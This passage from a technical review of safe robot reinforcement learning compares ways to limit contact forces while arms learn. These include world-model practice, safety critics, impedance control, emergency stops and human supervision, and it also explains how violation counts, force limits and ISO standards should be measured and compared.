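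The amount of data is also a problem. UNISafe used 30 recordings just to set the threshold for Jenga, while the incline has only ten demonstrations. With the same settings, the calculation needs at least nine held-back recordings, which would leave one demonstration for training.

The world model for Jenga also learned from 90 failures. On the incline, collecting failures could mean causing the hardware faults that the filter is supposed to prevent. In the simulated block task, a version that Seo and colleagues trained only on successes failed in 28% of attempts, compared with 20% for the full method.

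Like other pessimistic tests, the filter can also keep the robot from collecting useful data. In simulation, Hansen and Wang instead used one of their warning signals as a reward, so that the learner sought out situations it predicted poorly. Collecting 50 episodes of this data per task raised the planning score on ten new tasks from 0.276 to 0.325. Data from human players gave 0.362. Such a search would be risky on a real arm. Seo and colleagues suggest combining their filter with safe exploration, but leave this for future work.

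## What else keeps contact forces low during learning?

Several protections work even if no ensemble detects the danger. The robot can practise in a learned model instead of on hardware. When it does move on hardware, a safety critic can override risky actions, the arm can yield on contact, and software or a person can stop it. Yielding is especially useful because it limits steady force even when the learner's predictions are wrong. However, the main tests on real arms used policies already trained in simulation or in a world model, so they measured contact only after training.

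### Practising in a learned video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a system that practises in a learned world model, as DexWAC and WoVR+ do, but adds a safety limit. It improves a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. From each starting image, the policy proposes 16 attempts at the task, and a video model predicts what the camera would record during each one, eight actions at a time. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle at each step.

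The method scores an attempt by averaging its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision still counts in a long attempt. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for 16 of 160 steps and zero for the rest. The average over all steps is only 0.09, which is below the method's limit of 0.2, but the average of the 16 highest is 0.9.

Training favours attempts with a high value of

relative reward − η × relative cost,

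where both terms compare an attempt with the others in its group. The weight η rises when the average cost exceeds 0.2 and falls when it doesn't. The starting weight still mattered, because training involved only 20 to 100 updates. On one simulated task, the rate of success without a collision was 58% when η started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6.

The models need examples of collisions, which came from a simulator. For each group of four simulated tasks, they learned from 750 attempts with a collision and 750 without. Adapting the models to the real robot took 50 demonstrations per task, all without collisions.

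The finished policies then controlled real Franka arms in five tasks, such as putting a slice of bread into a toaster, with a box in the way. Each policy had ten attempts per task.

| Policy | Successes in 50 attempts | Successes without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10 | 5 |
| SafeVLA: safety limit, no world model | 20 | 18 |
| WoVR: world model, no safety limit | 33 | 11 |
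| SafeDojo: both | 38 | 35 |

Practice in a world model raised the success rate with or without a safety limit, but WoVR touched the box in two thirds of its successful attempts, while SafeDojo touched it in three of 38. These figures exclude contact during failed attempts. In the main simulated test, which counts contact in failed attempts too, SafeDojo touched an obstacle in about 27% of episodes, down from 36% before further training. When the obstacles moved to positions absent from training, SafeDojo succeeded without a collision in 49.6% of episodes, about the same as SafeVLA's 49.5%.

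Some of the risk moves from training to deployment because, as with other imagined practice, the policy may have adapted to the model's errors before it first acts on the real robot. Like the constraints in SAVED and LS3, the collision labels do not account for force, so they would not suit the incline, where the robot has to touch the block. *SafeDojo* recommends runtime monitoring and human oversight as additional protection.

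### Overriding a risky action

A robot that does practise on hardware can check each action before executing it. *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) adapts an earlier method, Recovery RL, which divides control between two policies. The task policy proposes an action, and a safety critic estimates its risk. If the risk is above a threshold, a recovery policy trained to minimise that risk acts instead. Recovery RL originally aimed to avoid contact, but the task in *SRL-VIC* requires it.

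In that task, a Franka arm pushes a peg through a maze without a camera. The peg is 30 millimetres wide and the channel is 50. Loose obstacles block part of the route, so the arm has to push hard enough to move them without exceeding a force limit.

The critic learns the risk from

risk = c + (1 − c) × 0.65 × expected risk at the next step,

where c is 1 if the robot breaks the force limit and 0 otherwise. A certain violation now has a risk of 1. If it is one step away, the risk is 0.65, and if it is two steps away, about 0.42. The recovery policy takes over only above 0.7, so an accurate critic would give it very little time to act. Errors in the critic's estimates could trigger it earlier or later.

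To train the critic, software moved a simulated arm in random directions from six places in the maze. Of the 40,018 recorded moves, 185 exceeded the force limit. On hardware, the same procedure would have exceeded the limit that many times before the robot began to learn its task.

The critic receives six force and torque readings but not the peg's position, so it cannot memorise where the walls are. This helped the finished system cope with rearranged walls. Before contact, however, the readings are close to zero whether the nearest wall is one millimetre away or ten, so the critic can judge a move only by its size, direction and stiffness. It is therefore better suited to stopping the arm from pressing harder after contact than to preventing the first impact.

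### Yielding on contact

Impedance control limits force by making the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected the gripper to its target. The force is

F = K(x_target − x) + D(v_target − v),

where x is the gripper's position, v its velocity, K the stiffness and D the damping. The spring pulls the gripper towards the target, and the damper keeps it from overshooting and oscillating.

Suppose the target lies two centimetres inside a rigid ramp. Once the gripper has stopped against the surface and the target is still, the damper contributes nothing. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the gripper presses with

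1,000 × 0.02 = 20 newtons.

At a stiffness K of 200 newtons per metre, the same two-centimetre error produces 4 newtons. A stiff position controller behaves like a spring with a much larger K, so that error can produce far more force.

Capping both the stiffness and the distance to the target limits the steady force, regardless of what the learner predicts. In the maze task, the policy can place the target up to three centimetres from the gripper's current position along each axis and choose a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. For a move along one axis, the steady force is therefore at most 9 newtons at the lowest stiffness and 30 at the highest.

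This calculation does not cover the impact itself. Softening the controller does little to reduce the force of a fast collision with a hard ramp, so the arm also has to approach slowly.

### Choosing the stiffness

A very soft arm may be unable to do its job. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of their system over 1,500 simulated training episodes, with three runs of each. The version with a fixed stiffness of 300 newtons per metre had the fewest violations but got stuck at the obstacles. The full system, which varies its stiffness, had the next fewest violations and the most successes. It learned to be stiff in the direction of travel and soft sideways, so the peg could push obstacles forward and give way at the walls.

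Removing the critic and recovery policy while keeping variable stiffness led to more violations, but this version still balanced successes and violations better than either fixed-stiffness version with a critic. Adjusting the stiffness therefore seems to have contributed more than overriding actions.

The trained policy completed 100 of 100 simulated tests without a violation. On a real Franka arm, with piles of bolts as obstacles in some trials, it succeeded in four of five trials. After retraining in simulation with noise added to the sensor readings, it succeeded in six of six. With only six trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 54%. Zhang and colleagues do not give their force limit in newtons, so readers cannot tell from the violation counts how hard the arm was allowed to push.

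Raising the stiffness K during contact also adds energy, because a spring stores ½Ke², where e is the distance to the target. If the controller raises K from 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre while the gripper is two centimetres from its target, the stored energy increases by 0.16 joules. Without losses, that is enough to accelerate an effective mass of three kilograms to about 0.33 metres per second. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues' survey of contact-rich tasks describes energy tanks, which are software accounts that limit how much energy the controller may add. *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026) develops a related method that keeps a variable-stiffness controller stable, and a safety critic that runs at high frequency so that it can intervene sooner.

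### Following a force limit

Different parts can tolerate different forces, so a controller tuned for one may damage another. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) trains a policy that receives the force limit as an input. A simulated Franka arm inserts a peg 30 millimetres into a hole tilted by 17 degrees. The policy adjusts the peg's path, the insertion speed and a controller gain that affects stiffness. It has no camera, but the simulator supplies the hole's exact position and the contact force. The system starts from a programmed insertion sequence.

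The controller keeps the gain within a range the user has approved. This does not guarantee that the contact force stays within its limit, because the force also depends on friction and alignment. The policy has to learn to stay within that limit, which ranged from 6.5 to 9 newtons in training.

Within the training conditions, the policy completed 85.8% of insertions without exceeding the force limit, compared with 50.1% for a fixed-gain controller. Its average peak force along the hole was only 6% lower, at 6.69 newtons compared with 7.14. Much of the improvement therefore came from completing more insertions. When He and Deng ignored the force limit, the learned policy completed about 97% of insertions and the fixed-gain controller about 70%.

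Both controllers were also tested in conditions unlike those used in training. The figures below are the percentages of insertions completed within the force limit.

| Change in conditions | Learned policy | Fixed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Softer contact | 94.8% | 34.6% |
| Stiffer contact | 32.5% | 0.7% |
| Friction above the training range | 14.9% | 0% |
| All changes together | 0% | 0% |

The last row combines these changes with larger errors in the hole's position and sensor noise. Compliance did not make the policy reliable when contact differed greatly from its training data, though the failed insertions may not have damaged anything.

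Giving the policy the force limit made the biggest difference when the limit was tight. At 6.5 newtons, the policy stayed within the limit in 36.9% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for a version that did not receive it. Across all training conditions, the gap was much smaller (85.8% against 82.4%) and could be due to chance. At 5.5 newtons, the policy never stayed within the limit, although it still completed most insertions. The hole's resistance may have been too high for such a gentle insertion.

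He and Deng tested whether the policy needed to adjust the gain during the insertion. They replaced its gain outputs with a constant value, still limited to the approved range, and left it in control of path and speed. Performance fell only slightly, so for a task like this, a well-chosen stiffness and careful control of speed may be enough.

### Collisions along the arm

*A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) addresses contact anywhere on the arm, including collisions that a soft gripper does not protect against, such as an elbow hitting a shelf. The policy uses a camera image and the gripper's position. It learned in simulation to wipe ink off a whiteboard, then controlled a real Franka Panda without further training.

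The controller detects a collision by comparing the arm's momentum with the momentum its motors should have produced. A difference means something is pushing on the arm. The calculation uses joint measurements and subtracts the expected force at the gripper, so ordinary wiping does not count as a collision. If the estimated outside torque at a joint exceeds 1.5 newton-metres, the controller stops holding the arm's posture against the contact. The Panda has seven joints, one more than it needs to place its gripper, so the elbow can give way while the gripper keeps wiping.

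During normal wiping, the force at the gripper peaked at about 5 newtons, well below the 40-newton limit. An earlier compliant controller performed similarly, since both made the gripper yield. The two controllers differed when Zhu and colleagues put a piece of black foam on the board, which made the image-based policy mistakenly move the arm to the right and into a plastic bottle. The estimated torque stayed below 5 newton-metres with the new controller and reached 10 with the earlier one. With the new controller, the bottle kept its shape, and a force gauge held in its place measured about a third as much force as with the earlier one.

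This test is close to what an exploring robot needs, because the policy made a mistake in a scene unlike its training data and the controller limited the consequences. However, it was a demonstration, and Zhu and colleagues don't report a failure rate over many collisions. The detector also responds with a delay because they filter its signal to prevent jitter. With their settings, a sudden torque of 10 newton-metres would take about 0.11 seconds to cross the threshold. An arm moving at 0.1 metres per second would travel about a centimetre in that time if nothing held it back.

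### Stopping the arm

Even a fast stop may come too late for the first impact. In the spring model of a collision, the force peaks after

(π/2) × √(m/k)

seconds, where m is the effective mass and k the stiffness of the surface. With three kilograms and a surface that yields five millimetres under 100 newtons, this takes about 19 milliseconds. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second has time to react. The learner on the incline, which decides every 80 milliseconds, does not. Stopping is more useful against sustained pressing, provided that the arm also releases its force.

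Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine an emergency stop with force feedback in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*. Their six-joint UR5e arm pushes a wooden block about seven centimetres wide to within four centimetres of a target. The arm has a force and torque sensor and fingertip touch sensors, and a camera locates the block using printed markers. They trained the policy in simulation.

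At each step where the measured contact force reaches 50 newtons, the policy receives a signal and loses 0.2 points of reward. A correction proportional to the measured force also changes the commanded motion so that the arm yields. On the real robot, software limits the speed to 0.1 metres per second and stops the arm if a joint torque exceeds a threshold.

The reward penalty is weak on its own. The policy loses one point for every step before the block reaches its target, so finishing one step sooner offsets the penalty for five steps of contact above 50 newtons, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The yielding motion and the emergency stop still apply when pressing harder would let the policy finish sooner.

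Lin and colleagues tested each of four versions ten times on the real arm and counted any collision as a failure. Force sensing and the safety measures raised the success rate, although all versions did much worse than in simulation. Lin and colleagues do not report the measured forces, so we cannot tell how much gentler the contact was.

A force limit also does not account for how long the force lasts. A contact of 40 newtons for ten milliseconds has an impulse (force multiplied by time) of 0.4 newton-seconds, while the same force for five seconds has an impulse of 200 newton-seconds. Both contacts stay under a 50-newton limit. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend also limiting the force's rate of change and the impulse, with stricter values for fragile surfaces.

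### What a supervisor can add

A person can stop the robot for reasons that no sensor threshold covers, such as a cup about to tip over. The pilot of Kahn and colleagues' drone intervened during learning by taking over before a crash. HIL-SERL makes human intervention a regular part of training a physical robot that learns from images. Taking over can help more than stopping, because the person can steer the robot back to a useful position and show it a better action.

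Human supervisors react too slowly to soften an impact that has already begun. If a supervisor needs a quarter of a second to react, a gripper moving at 0.4 metres per second travels ten centimetres before they respond. The supervisor has to anticipate the mistake, so supervision works best when the robot moves slowly and the danger is visible. It works less well when a gripper is pressing hard into a ramp but looks still.

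Interventions also make safety harder to measure. A training run may finish without a fault because the policy acted safely or because the supervisor intervened in time. To tell these apart, a study would need to report how often the supervisor took over and the contact forces, not only success rates and training times.

### Is compliance enough without prediction?

Compliance and supervision are useful because they do not require the learner to recognise unfamiliar situations. Limits on stiffness and distance to the target cap the steady force even when every ensemble member is wrong. They apply from the first episode, when a learned model is least reliable. They are also cheap if the arm already measures joint torque, because it then needs little extra hardware to yield on contact.

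An arm that yields can be too weak for its task, as can one with fixed torque limits. For example, holding a one-kilogram block on a frictionless 30-degree ramp takes 4.9 newtons along the slope. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a target two centimetres ahead of the gripper, the arm pushes with only 4 newtons, so the block slides back. The robot can move the target farther ahead or raise the stiffness, but either change allows more force if the gripper hits the ramp instead of the block.

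A soft spring can also release a jammed object abruptly. To push with 10 newtons, the target position has to be five centimetres ahead of the arm at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, but only one centimetre ahead at 1,000. The soft spring then stores 0.25 joules and the stiff one 0.05. If a jammed block comes free, the softer arm may travel farther before it settles. Damping reduces this lurch, as does a controller that moves the target back when the resistance disappears.

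Many harmful outcomes involve little force. An arm can tip a full glass, drop a bottle or pull the wrong block from a Jenga tower while staying far below 40 newtons. Yielding fingers may even contribute to a drop if they give way under the object's weight. To prevent such accidents, a model or a person must predict what will happen to the object.

Compliance is therefore better suited to protecting the arm and the ramp from steady pressing, while prediction is better suited to avoiding spills, drops and fast impacts. A robot can use both, for example by limiting stiffness at all times and using a world model to reject plans that would drop the object. The experiments do not show how much an ensemble would add to a compliant arm that learns from images. Researchers could test this by training MoDem-V2 with an impedance controller on the incline, with and without its disagreement penalty, and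 measuring contact force and failed pushes. If both versions kept the force equally low, the penalty would not be needed to protect the hardware, although it might still help the robot learn.

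## How is safety weighed against learning speed?

A robot that stays switched off never breaks a safety limit, as Zanella and colleagues point out, so a safety score means little without a measure of what the robot learned. Studies measure safety and learning in different ways, and the choice of measures can change which method looks best. Caution usually reduces exploration somewhat, but on a real arm it can still save time overall because faults interrupt training.

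### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Violation count | How often the robot broke a limit | How badly it broke the limit, and how long it practised |
| Violations per episode | The average risk of one attempt | The length of an attempt, and changes during training |
| Cumulative cost | Total harm, if the cost grows with severity | Whether the harm came from one blow or many light touches |
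| Peak force | The hardest moment | How often hard contact happened, and how long it lasted |
| Mean of the highest forces | Repeated or sustained hard contact | A single short blow |
| Collision energy | The severity of impacts | Slow pressing, which involves almost no kinetic energy |
| Hardware faults | Events that stop the arm | Damage below the arm's own limits, such as a scratched ramp |
| Human interventions | The supervisor's workload | Whether the supervisor stepped in too early or too late |
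| Successes per violation | Progress and safety in one number | Which of the two changed |

Even a simple count of violations requires a rule for when one ends and the next begins. If the gripper presses too hard for 1.6 seconds, a program that checks the force every 80 milliseconds could record one violation or 20. Studies also set different force limits. He and Deng trained with limits of 6.5 to 9 newtons, Xiang and colleagues counted forces above 40, Lin and colleagues used 50, and Lancaster and colleagues used 100. A push of 45 newtons exceeds the limit in the first two studies but not in the other two, so their violation counts aren't comparable.

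Averaging the highest readings, as Kuo and colleagues did for their stirring robot, can hide a short impact. Suppose one impact produces four readings of 200 newtons, and the other 996 readings are 5 newtons. The highest 3% then average only 31 newtons. The peak reading shows the impact, but it would be the same if the robot had hit the bowl 50 times equally hard.

The recorded peak also depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. In the earlier spring-model example, contact lasts about 38 milliseconds, twice as long as the force takes to peak. A program that reads the force every 80 milliseconds would miss about half of these impacts completely.

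Successes per violation gives one number to compare, and Recovery RL uses a ratio of this kind. But 90 successes with 30 violations give the same ratio as six successes with two, and the ratio is undefined when there are no violations. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues recommend ratios for comparing large numbers of settings during development, and separate counts of successes and violations for final results. They also advise against combining success, safety and efficiency into a single score, because a low score could then mean either a failed task or a hard collision.

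### Why different measures rank the same learners differently

In this invented example, three learners each practise for 200 episodes. The fast learner soon reaches an 80% success rate but keeps taking risks. The slow learner moves so slowly that its episodes last twice as long as the others'.

| | Fast learner | Steady learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes to reach 80% success | 50 | 120 | 180 |
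| Violations before 80% success | 8 | 12 | 17 |
| Total violations in 200 episodes | 24 | 15 | 18 |
| Total steps | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Violations per 1,000 steps | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The fast learner has the fewest violations before 80% success, the steady learner has the fewest in total, and the slow learner has the fewest per step. Violations before 80% success matter most if training stops at that point, while the total is more relevant if the robot has to practise for a fixed number of episodes.

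Violations per step can be misleading during learning, because a robot can lower the rate by waiting in empty space. Another measure counts violations before the robot reaches a target success rate. A robot that never reaches the target has no final count, and leaving it out of the results makes the method look better than it is.

### How many episodes is a violation worth?

Suppose learner A reaches the target success rate in 100 episodes with 12 violations, and learner B needs 160 episodes but has only two violations. If each violation costs as much as v episodes, the total costs are

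A: 100 + 12v

B: 160 + 2v.

B takes 60 more episodes than A and avoids 10 violations. If one violation counts as much as v extra episodes, the two are equally good when v = 60/10 = 6. A is better when v is lower, and B is better when it is higher.

If an episode and its reset take 30 seconds and a person needs 10 minutes to clear a fault, v is 20. A then takes 170 minutes and B takes 100, although B needs 60% more episodes.

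The time lost can vary widely between violations. Suppose 19 out of 20 violations lose only one episode's worth of time, but the other one breaks a part and stops work for eight hours, or 960 episodes. The average loss is then about 49 episodes, eight times the break-even value of 6, even though a typical violation loses only one. The average depends almost entirely on how often parts break, which is very hard to estimate from an experiment with 12 violations.

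The break-even value is also sensitive to chance. If A had ten violations and B had four, the value would rise from 6 to 10. No number of saved episodes justifies some harms, such as an injury to a person. In such cases, the comparison should start with a safety limit and consider learning speed only among the methods that meet it.

### What a clean record proves

A robot that completes 100 episodes without a violation may still be fairly dangerous. If the chance of a violation is p in every episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

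p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

If a robot completes n episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate per episode is roughly 3/n. The record therefore rules out only violation rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation, or 25 hours at 30 seconds each. MoDem-V2 learned its tasks on the real arm from about two hours of data or less.

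Comparing two methods is even harder. If one has a violation in 2% of episodes and the other in 1%, each needs about 2,300 episodes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Recording the force in every episode gives more information than counting violations. Under a 100-newton limit, a robot whose pushes all peak below 30 newtons and one whose pushes often reach 95 both have no violations, but the second is closer to one. Estimating how often either robot would exceed 100 newtons still requires an assumption about forces higher than any it has produced.

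### Changing policies and few training runs

The 3% calculation assumes that every episode carries the same risk, but a learning robot's policy keeps changing. Suppose the risk is 10% in each of the first 20 episodes and 0.5% in each of the next 80. The expected number of violations is 2.4 in 100 episodes, so the average risk is 2.4% per episode, about a quarter of the early risk and almost five times the later risk. A record without violations also doesn't guarantee that the next policy update will be safe. To estimate the risk of the finished policy, researchers have to stop updating it and test it in new episodes.

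Episodes in the same training run are not independent, since one bad update can cause several violations in a row. Suppose researchers record five runs of 100 episodes, and outcomes within a run have a correlation of only 0.05. They can then estimate the average violation rate only about as precisely as they could with 84 independent episodes.

Repeating the whole training process shows how much the result depends on the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. If none of five runs goes badly, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, or 63% with only three runs. The real race-car tests used five runs for SOOPER and three for SBSRL, too few to rule out a substantial share of bad runs.

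Zhang and colleagues warn that reporting only the best run or a single seed can hide unsafe failures. They recommend reporting the range of settings searched and using separate seeds for tuning and testing. On a real robot, tuning also causes wear and violations. If researchers try five settings with 12 violations each, the robot has had 60 violations before the reported experiment begins.

### When a fault ends the run

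An early fault, like MoDem's on the real incline, can make a dangerous method look safe when methods are compared by total violations. A learner that stops after its first fault has one violation, while a safer one that practises for 500 episodes might have five.

A fairer estimate accounts for the time each robot was at risk. Suppose three runs fault after 10, 25 and 40 minutes, and two others complete the planned hour without a fault. Averaging only the three fault times gives 25 minutes, or 2.4 faults per hour. But across all five runs, there were three faults in 195 minutes of practice, or about 0.9 faults per hour. This estimate still assumes a constant risk, so a graph of how many runs are still going at each time would be more informative.

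Success rates have a similar problem. If the two surviving runs end with 80% success and the other three never produce a usable policy, the average is 80% across those two runs but 32% across all five.

### Limits for people, joints and objects

Lancaster and colleagues used a 100-newton threshold in simulation, but it is not a general safety limit. Published limits for contact with people come from ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that ISO/TS 15066 covered robots that share a task with people, which the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, did not address.

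ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the new edition of the standard's second part, incorporates most of the 2016 requirements. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits did not change, so the earlier figures for the back of a hand still apply. The limits are in an informative annex, so they are guidance, but the section on limiting power and force is among the requirements.

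The limits come largely from a University of Mainz study that measured when slow pressure began to hurt 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second. A sustained push of 100 newtons would be below the 140-newton limit for the back of a hand, but it could still exceed a pressure limit. The push produces 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 500 on an edge of 0.2 square centimetres. The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that pressure limits are particularly important for sharp edges, and that force limits usually matter for large contact areas.

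A person's body can also move away from an impact, unlike a ramp bolted to a table. To account for this, Zanella and colleagues use the effective masses of both the robot, m_R, and the body part, m_H. Their energy equation gives a peak force of

F = v√(k × m_R × m_H/(m_R + m_H)).

If the robot's mass is three kilograms and the body part's is one, the peak force is half what it would be against a fixed surface of the same stiffness. A hand trapped against a table cannot recoil, so this reduction disappears.

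None of these limits is designed to protect the robot or the objects it handles. A push of 100 newtons can overload a robot's wrist joint, and 10 newtons may break a delicate part. The standard also assumes a workplace with restricted public access, where the people near the robot are working adults, so it would be a poor basis for deciding how hard a robot may press near a child at home.

### Does caution have to slow learning?

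Caution slows learning when a task requires actions far outside the robot's experience. Suppose the demonstrations used pushes of 10 newtons, but a heavier block needs 25. If the robot raises its force limit by 10% after every ten safe episodes, it needs about 100 episodes to reach that force. A robot that raised its limit faster might find the right force within a few attempts. Vignola and colleagues criticise earlier safe-exploration methods for being too conservative, and Zhang and colleagues expect that a safe method may need longer training or succeed less often.

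However, bold exploration can also waste data. If a gripper jams against the ramp after ten of an episode's 50 steps, the remaining 40 steps produce nearly identical images and no reward. The robot may learn that this push fails, but it doesn't need 40 examples to do so. If the robot faults, a person also has to spend time clearing the fault and resetting the scene.

Caution did not slow MoDem-V2's learning in simulation, but it did slow learning for the real drone that Kahn and colleagues trained. For the arm that Kuo and colleagues trained, only excessive caution prevented learning.

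Caution need not slow learning if good actions are close to familiar ones and the limits relax as the robot gains experience. On real hardware, caution can save time even when it requires more episodes, provided that the faults it prevents would take long enough to clear. Most simulated comparisons miss this advantage because they count only steps or episodes.

### What a fair comparison would measure

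Most cautious methods have a setting that controls how cautious they are, such as the weight on disagreement. Comparing two methods at one setting each may only show that one was set more cautiously. Researchers could test several settings of each method and plot violations against the time needed to reach a target success rate. A method is clearly better if it has fewer violations at the same learning speed. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how serious a violation is.

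Zhang and colleagues recommend that studies report at least task success, violations and their severity, efficiency, and variation between runs. They suggest presenting results at three levels of detail: overall figures such as the maximum force, trends across episodes or runs, and measurements from individual episodes. On the incline, these could be the hardest push in training, a graph of successes and violations over time, and the force during one failed push. They also recommend testing under changed conditions, such as different friction or stiffness.

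For a robot that learns on hardware, learning time should include resets, faults and repairs as well as motion. Every run should count, including those that a fault ended early. The force sensor should take readings fast enough to record short impacts, even if the learner receives only camera images. A sensor under the ramp would also detect gripper contacts that fingertip sensors miss. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) describes test methods for contact with people, covering the measuring instrument, its calibration and its force sensors. Robot-learning researchers could adapt these methods for contact with objects.

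In a review of work up to August 2025, Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark that compared approaches to safety on the same contact-rich task under matched conditions. They noted that safety benchmarks such as Safety Gymnasium are mostly abstract and lack a standard way to evaluate contact force.

ContactBench 1.0, the 2026 benchmark by Xiang and colleagues, fills part of this gap by measuring force on a real arm that works from camera images. But its policies did not learn by trial and error, so the results do not show how much practice a robot would need to learn that way or how hard it would press while learning.

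A benchmark that also measured learning would need a lot of robot time. Testing four methods in five runs of two hours each would take 40 hours, not counting resets, repairs or tuning. Testing each method at three levels of caution would take 120 hours. Researchers could narrow down the settings in simulation and test only the most promising ones on the real arm. They would still need to include an incautious method for comparison, which might break the arm.
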